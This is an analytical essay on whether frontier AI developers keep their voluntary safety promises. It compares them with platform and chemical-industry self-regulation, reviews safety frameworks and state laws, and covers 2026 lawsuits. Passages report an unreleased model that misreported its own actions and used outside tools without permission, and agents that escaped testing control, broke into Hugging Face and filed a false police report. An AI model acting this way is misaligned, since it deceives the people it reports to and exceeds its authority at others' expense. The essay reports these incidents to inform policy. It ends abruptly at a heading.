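The social media and AI industries both reward companies for moving fast. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google decided within days to prepare a range of AI products. According to a *New York Times* article that Harris attached to his testimony, Google's top lawyer introduced a "green lane" to speed up safety reviews. One item for discussion was what the company was missing "in order to fast-track approvals". At Microsoft, an executive told staff it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. Google's reviewers did win a limited release, but the company said the executives on the review council had no power to decide how it released products.

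The companies also control the evidence. Meta knows how often it wrongly removes political posts, and an AI developer knows how its model did in tests before release and what customers have used it for. In both industries, outsiders mostly see what the company decides to publish.

Employees in both industries have also given warnings. Whistleblowers exposed how platforms put profit ahead of protecting users. According to Pielemeier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". The letter shows that many employees are worried, but not that managers have overruled them. Anthropic's chief executive himself called for slower development two months later. The reviewers at Google who wanted to keep their usual standards in December 2022 more closely resemble the platforms' frustrated safety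 staff.

### Where AI developers differ

Platforms mostly police what other people write, and users post billions of items a day. An AI developer trains the system that produces the words, and can test it before anyone else uses it. This makes some promises easier to keep and leaves the developer with fewer excuses for breaking them. For example, OpenAI can check in advance whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights.

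The law also treats the two industries differently. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, report that most legal experts expect no similar protection for language models, because the model produces the text. Families of people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots have already sued, and so has a Minnesota solar contractor over false statements about his business. If such claims succeed, AI developers will have a financial reason to be careful, which platforms mostly lacked.

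The developers' published rules were still thin in December 2025, when Carozza and Nossel, who both sit on the Oversight Board, compared them. Meta had about 80 pages of standards for its social media sites and just over three for its AI. OpenAI had created a council of mental health experts, but the council's advice was not binding. All but one of the council's members lived in North America, although people use OpenAI's products in more than 150 countries.

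A company can sincerely want a law and still use the lack of one as a reason to do nothing. Supporters of the AI companies often point out that their leaders ask for regulation, as Sam Altman did before the Senate in May 2023, and several have published detailed plans since. But Facebook asked for regulation too, so this sets the AI companies apart less than it seems to. In January 2020, Facebook declined to stop political campaigns from aiming advertisements at narrow groups of voters, on the grounds that governments should set such limits for the whole industry. Google had already restricted the practice on its own.

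A more important difference may be who pays. Platforms earn most of their money from advertisers, who did little to enforce the European code. In its first year no individual brand signed it, and advertisements kept appearing on disinformation sites. Many of an AI developer's customers are businesses that build the model into their own products. A bank whose chatbot gives customers bad advice will suffer directly, so it has reason to ask for test results before buying and to drop the model if it proves unreliable.

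Business customers, however, mainly want protection from harm to themselves. A bank cares whether a model leaks its clients' data, but it has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Some customers' demands, such as zero data retention, make oversight harder.

### How far the comparison goes

The same history also provides some support for voluntary promises. Under the European code, platforms gave the public searchable libraries of political advertisements years before the DSA applied, and the code's text later became part of the system for enforcing that law. Meta kept its promise to obey the Oversight Board's orders even when it disagreed with them. The FTC could pursue Facebook partly because the company had put its privacy promises in writing. Carozza and Nossel add that platforms have become better at removing harmful posts, and that even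 Musk's X still takes down child exploitation and harassment.

Those achievements show that voluntary promises can work. But most came where the promise was narrow, as with a single post or a public list of advertisements, or where a government was watching closely. The companies did much worse when they chose their own measures and nobody outside could require them to answer.

The platforms' record is also weak evidence of whether a particular AI developer is honest. OpenAI and Anthropic took no part in these cases, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what Facebook told its users in 2009. The record is more direct evidence about Google, Meta and Musk, although their AI businesses face different laws and customers from their social media platforms. The cases also don't show how often companies break promises, since critics naturally choose the failures.

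The comparison is most useful for judging the design of the companies' promises. The White House accord shares several weaknesses with the early European code: each company writes its own standards, nobody has agreed on common measures, and a signatory can leave without penalty. The accord's auditors could avoid some of these problems if they collect their own evidence and report results that outsiders can compare. The European experience also suggests that if Congress turns the accord into law, some signatories will probably try to narrow their promises before anyone can enforce them.

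## The case that competition undoes promises

A company can make a promise in good faith and still break it because keeping it would mean falling behind its rivals. Facebook seems to have meant it when it set out to show people fewer viral videos, but it changed course once TikTok was winning over its users. On the day of the 2026 White House accord, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that "race dynamics" were driving unsafe decisions by frontier developers. If he is right, a more honest chief executive would not help much, since they would face the same rivals.

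### A two-company example

In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B have each promised to test every new model fully before release, and each can keep that promise or rush. If both test fully, each earns 3. If both rush, neither gains an advantage and both release faultier products, so each earns 2. If only one rushes, it wins customers from the other and earns 4, while the company that tests earns 1.

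| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| A rushes | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to test their models before release. If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. A therefore earns more by rushing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both companies rush and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

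A promise does not change these numbers if there is no penalty for breaking it. Suppose that a company that breaks its promise loses p if outsiders discover the breach, which happens with probability q. The expected penalty for rushing is then qp. If its rival tests, the company can expect 4 − qp from rushing and 3 from testing. If its rival rushes, it can expect 2 − qp from rushing and 1 from testing. Testing is the better choice in both cases only if qp is greater than 1.

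If outsiders discover one breach in five, q is 0.2 and p must exceed 5. A company that rushes alone can earn only 4, so even a fine that took all its earnings would not deter it. If outsiders discovered nine breaches in ten, a penalty of just over 1.1 would be enough. The penalty could also be lost customers or the resignation of good engineers.

In the example, the companies choose only once, but developers release new models every few months. Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks it, and rushes from then on. A company that rushes first gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, because it earns 2 instead of 3. If there is always at least an even chance of another round, rushing first leaves the company no better off on average, even without a penalty.

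This makes cooperation more plausible, but only if each company can see when the other has rushed and neither believes that the current round will decide the whole contest. A developer that expects to automate AI research soon and leave its rivals permanently behind has little reason to fear what they will do in the next round.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, the 2019 paper that treats safety as a collective action problem, suggests ways to make cooperation more likely, several of which would change numbers in the table. Companies could share the benefits of joint caution, which would raise the 3, or protect a company that tests alone from heavy losses, which would raise the 1. They could also reduce the advantage of rushing alone, which would lower the 4. The accident at Three Mile Island lowered the 2 for the nuclear operators, because they concluded that carelessness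 at any plant could close them all.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disputes the assumption that caution mostly costs a company money. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice there. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. In the example, good engineers who prefer a careful employer would raise what a company earns by testing, and the dilemma would disappear if they raised it by more than 1.

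Amodei gives no figures for this effect, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to move others towards good practice, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

### What Responsible Care did for chemical plants

The chemical industry's record is better evidence than an invented example, because researchers could measure what companies did after making a promise. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started. Every member had to accept the programme's principles and its codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies.

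Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes, but in the programme's early years it did not do so, and it did not require outside inspections.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in their 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must by law report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, because some do far more harm per tonne than others. They then estimated normal releases for a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. This let them compare the progress of members with that of similar companies outside the programme.

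They found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The two-company example predicts this result when the penalty is close to zero. A member benefited from the programme's good name whether or not it paid for cleaner equipment, and the association was not expelling members that did little.

King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. Economists call this adverse selection. When outsiders cannot tell good performers from poor ones, a badge of good conduct is most valuable to a company with a bad record, which joins for the reputation. As more poor performers join, outsiders learn less from the badge, and good performers have less reason to want it. This finding calls for some caution, because Responsible Care was a condition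 of membership in the trade association, and many companies had joined long before the programme existed.

Later studies mostly supported King and Lenox on pollution. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*. Heavier polluters tended to join Responsible Care, whereas a forestry programme that did expel companies for breaking its rules tended to attract cleaner ones. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of company that joined Responsible Care. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

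The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. This is plausibly because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment, injures its staff and puts its name in the news, while the neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. A company therefore has its own reasons to keep a promise about explosions, and a shared code can help it do so.

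Adverse selection is probably a smaller problem among frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them and nearly all have signed at least one commitment. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and Nvidia joined them later. The slower improvement of Responsible Care's members is a more relevant warning, because an AI developer could also rely on a joint pledge for its reputation while doing less work than the other signatories. Researchers detected the chemical companies' slower improvement only because the law required every large plant to report its releases, whether or not its owner belonged to the programme.

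### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies address the problem of competition in their own safety frameworks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists, as a shared feature, a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability emerges before the company has the right safeguards. Several companies have also said what they might do if a rival did not stop.

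OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability before deploying it. For a "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

When OpenAI announced the new version of its Preparedness Framework, it included an exception for competition: if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism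 of both the clause and OpenAI's decision to make testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

There is a reasonable argument for the exception. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, OpenAI barely makes the public safer by holding back a similar one, and it loses customers to a less careful company. But a second dangerous model can still add to the danger, because it may be better at some steps of the work or correctly answer a question that the rival's model gets wrong. If every developer reasons this way, each can also use the last release to justify its own.

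OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline. A company that must stay stricter than its rival cannot match the rival's worst behaviour, and one that must announce an adjustment gives customers and employees a chance to object. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The exception also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, because its release allows the others to relax theirs.

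Anthropic started with a firmer promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Ordinary commercial competition would not have justified a looser approach, which the policy allowed only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

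In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because its own share of the added risk would then be small. In that case it would also acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause about six months later.

The third version of the policy, introduced in February 2026 and since revised, drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks all frontier developers should do, and it has moved much of the most demanding material into its recommendations for the industry. For its own part, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that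 it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a company might be unable to protect its models from the most capable state hackers without government help.

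The argument about pace closely matches the two-company example, because Anthropic is declining to be the company that tests alone and earns 1. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling new models, and Anthropic adopted it before the old promise had ever forced the company to announce a pause. To its credit, Anthropic changed the text openly instead of keeping the promise on paper and interpreting it loosely later.

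Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Meta built the comparison with rivals into its definition of "critical" risk. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, it promised to stop developing a model that reached this level if it could not reduce the risk. But a model would reach that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that existing tools did not already make possible. Once a rival had released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's own might no longer count as critical, even if the framework had not changed.

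xAI set some numerical targets in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. For instance, its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests. A number like this does not change when a rival releases something worse, though xAI can rewrite it whenever it likes.

### OpenAI withholds a finished model

OpenAI's decision to cancel a model release in the autumn of 2026 counts against the view that competition always overrides developers' safety commitments. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release for safety reasons.

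The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

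OpenAI gave up the sales and publicity of a launch and some of the return on training the model. It did so shortly before its developer conference, where it has often introduced new products. The company has not published an estimate of what it lost. The loss may have been small, because OpenAI still had the previous model to sell and told Zeff that it expected its future models to be even more capable. A developer that drops one model and releases a better one soon afterwards loses some time but probably doesn't fall behind its competitors.

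OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision. A business that uses Codex does not want a program that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Because the harm would have fallen directly on OpenAI's customers, the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that pleased its customers but could help someone else make a weapon.

It is also unclear whether any promise played a part. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for its dishonesty and its tendency to exceed its authority. The company attributed the decision to its own release standards. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or when it ships a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest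 AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). But she described an especially high bar only for models that reach users, which leaves open how much the company's own staff could keep using the model.

OpenAI has also begun to describe standards for earlier stages. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it has not yet promised to meet that standard. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the company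 was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

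Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, six weeks would be half of that lead. The risk is somewhat smaller for a company that is speeding up, and the evaluator METR had estimated earlier that month that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

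Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, at $83 each, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the price had dipped below that the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. One day's trading is poor evidence of a decision's effect, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But the rise fits poorly with the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

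Outsiders also wondered whether the delay was real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule.

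The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the postponed run can start from a better design.

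Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose customers if a rival launches first during a six-week delay, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial risk than that the world has gained much time to prepare. Anthropic could still use the six weeks to improve its security, which would make the new model harder to steal whenever it is ready.

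Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout that process, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Using the same group's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both effects are larger than that of the six-week delay because the wait applies to every new frontier model.

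Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought Dario Amodei's offer to pace the frontier was hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likened the new offer to slowing only to 85.

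Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own. The gap suggests roughly how much competition shortens the wait at a company that says it wants to be careful. The estimate is rough because Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and a first step, and a company may sensibly try a new procedure on a small scale. But because it is an experiment, Anthropic could also end the wait without breaking a promise. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei still considers halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

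OpenAI does not want to remove competition either. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, argued that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement that stopped developers from competing at the expense of safety would therefore have to leave them free to compete on price and quality.

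The letter that frontier AI employees signed in July 2026 asked for a way to slow development if necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi defended it, arguing that companies, and eventually governments, would have to cooperate and would do so badly if they had not prepared. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for collective action by developers, together with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier. In the two-company example, those measures would raise the penalty p and the probability q that outsiders discover a breach.

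## The case for putting law behind the promises

Advocates of co-regulation want to give a public authority the power to enforce companies' promises, so that companies have more reason to keep them. Legislators can write company practice into statute, state attorneys general can treat a false safety claim as deception, and private groups can sue. All three were happening by late 2026, although several of the companies that made the promises had opposed the laws.

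### Statutes that take over company practice

California was the first American state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site, traces the law to a state report on frontier AI, published in June 2025, which recommended basing policy on empirical research and increasing transparency.

The law's main duty closely follows the Seoul commitments, though nobody could fine companies for breaking those. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework on its website. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide, explains that the framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, its cybersecurity and its internal governance. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure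 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company must follow its framework and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

SB 53 also makes the 2023 promise to report on new models binding. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that a developer can comply through its existing system cards if they contain the required information. The promise applied only when a company released a model, but the law also requires large developers to send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

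New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

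| Law | Earlier promise it makes binding | Who it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) and a report on each new model (White House, 2023) | Frontier developers; the framework is only for those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) and share information about dangers with government (White House, 2023) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
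| SB 315, Illinois | Publish a safety framework (Seoul); it also requires an outside audit, which companies promised only later, in the 2026 accord | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Set thresholds and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable (Seoul) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

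The American penalties are low. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. For the smallest company that must publish a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002%, far less than the company could gain by releasing a major model a few days earlier. The fine may still matter because an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would alarm customers and investors, though their reaction would then be most of the penalty.

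Under the AI Act, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. The Act sets general duties for these developers, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate.

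The code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to making the most demanding Seoul promise enforceable. A signatory must decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Usually, it must also bring in independent evaluators. The company still proposes the levels, but it has to explain them to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question them.

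When the Commission published its list in August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list. The Act itself binds all these companies if they offer their models in the EU.

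Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Four months is little time to build a case against a large company, so the code's effect on developers' conduct is still hard to judge.

### How a published promise becomes a liability

Laws against deception can apply to a developer's promises even when no statute requires what was promised. The usual American test is whether a statement is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission used this kind of law against Facebook over its privacy settings, and an official could likewise compare what an AI developer says about its safety practices with what it does.

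How a company words its promise makes a large difference in court. If a developer writes, "We monitor every test of our models around the clock," but switches the monitoring off at weekends, its statement is false. "We will publish test results with every release" is harder to use in court, because breaking a promise is not always deception. An official would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or went on repeating it after dropping the practice. A court would probably dismiss "We take safety seriously" as puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague for anyone to rely on.

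California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, is especially useful for enforcing such statements. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that legislators deliberately made the law broad enough to cover new forms of deception.

A lawsuit against Nike shows how the law can apply to a company's claims of good conduct. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued the company over letters and press releases defending conditions at its suppliers' factories in Asia. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that these were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false or misleading. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether they were. While the case was pending, Nike declined to publish its annual corporate responsibility report. Liability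 can make a company's statements more accurate, but it can also lead the company to make fewer of them.

Courts also tend to protect companies that make vague statements. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned over breaches of its code of ethics, shareholders sued the company for promoting the code. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, largely because such a code expresses aspirations and does not guarantee compliance. By that reasoning, an AI company that promises "prudence" takes less legal risk than one that promises a particular test by a particular date.

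SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to have a framework, so they cannot avoid liability by publishing nothing. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the changes that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

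A dispute in February 2026 tested how much legal force adds to developers' promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required that models posing a high cybersecurity risk have special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project argued that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

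Because of SB 53, the dispute over whether OpenAI had kept its word was also about whether it had broken the law. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could complain but not sue. The law's good-faith exemption could also protect a company that had sincerely misread an unclear sentence in its own framework. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could have asked OpenAI to clarify the sentence.

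### The lawsuits of 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would violate the Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, an activity that interferes with rights shared by the whole community.

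In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to stop a model from breaking out. Meanwhile, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

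OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out one company for a problem every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the break-in OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

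Bonta bases his case on general assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and does not name the White House, Seoul or 2022 commitments. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. Under the older laws, he does not have to show that anyone faced a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. If a court finds that general assurances can be deceptive, companies will have even more reason to worry about the detailed ones in their safety frameworks. Under the nuisance claim, a company could be liable for dangerous testing even if it had never promised anything.

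Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation. Counting that way could lead to a very large penalty for OpenAI, because millions of ChatGPT users might have seen its statements.

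Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, had already sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September. Duball called this a class action, but according to Bot Mutiny's fuller account, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST sued over its own injury and sought no damages. It wants a court to forbid OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents.

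LASST bases its case on California's computer crime law, so it does not need to prove that OpenAI broke a published commitment. It also cites a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

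The group's hardest task may be to show that it has a right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Hugging Face was the obvious victim, but it did not sue. LASST argues that it suffered such a loss because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. A 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court offers some support, holding that an organisation could sue after diverting staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. A judge would still have to decide whether LASST's briefings were a comparable loss.

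On 12 November four advocacy groups sued every company that had signed the White House accord except Nvidia. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other incidents in which agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want the court to order the companies to change their conduct. The case could set rules for the whole industry, which would address OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

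Florida's suit relies more directly on what a company told its customers. In June the state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its deceptive trade practices law, alleging that they had aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some plan killings (summarized in EPIC 2026). In September Florida also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A judge who granted that request would be using a consumer protection case to impose an oversight requirement that Congress has not enacted.

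### Whether promises prepare the way for law

Lawsuits come after the harm and can take years, so supporters of enforcement still want statutes. They disagree with critics of self-regulation about whether voluntary promises help get those statutes passed.

California's law is good evidence that voluntary commitments can become the basis for legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two years after Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, and it requires companies to write the kind of framework they were already writing. Brookings, a research institute, describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building up evidence for later rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar ones.

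The 2026 accord's sentence about codifying its steps also leaves room for legislation, but it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill. The people involved also read the accord differently. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the job as done.

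The accord's promise of an outside audit also followed a law. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, two months before the signing, and four of the six signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) were plainly large enough to expect such a requirement to apply to them. Companies that expect a rule have good reason to adopt their own version early, because they gain experience and may influence the details. If that is why these companies signed, the promise resulted from the law or the prospect of it.

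### Whether promises put law off

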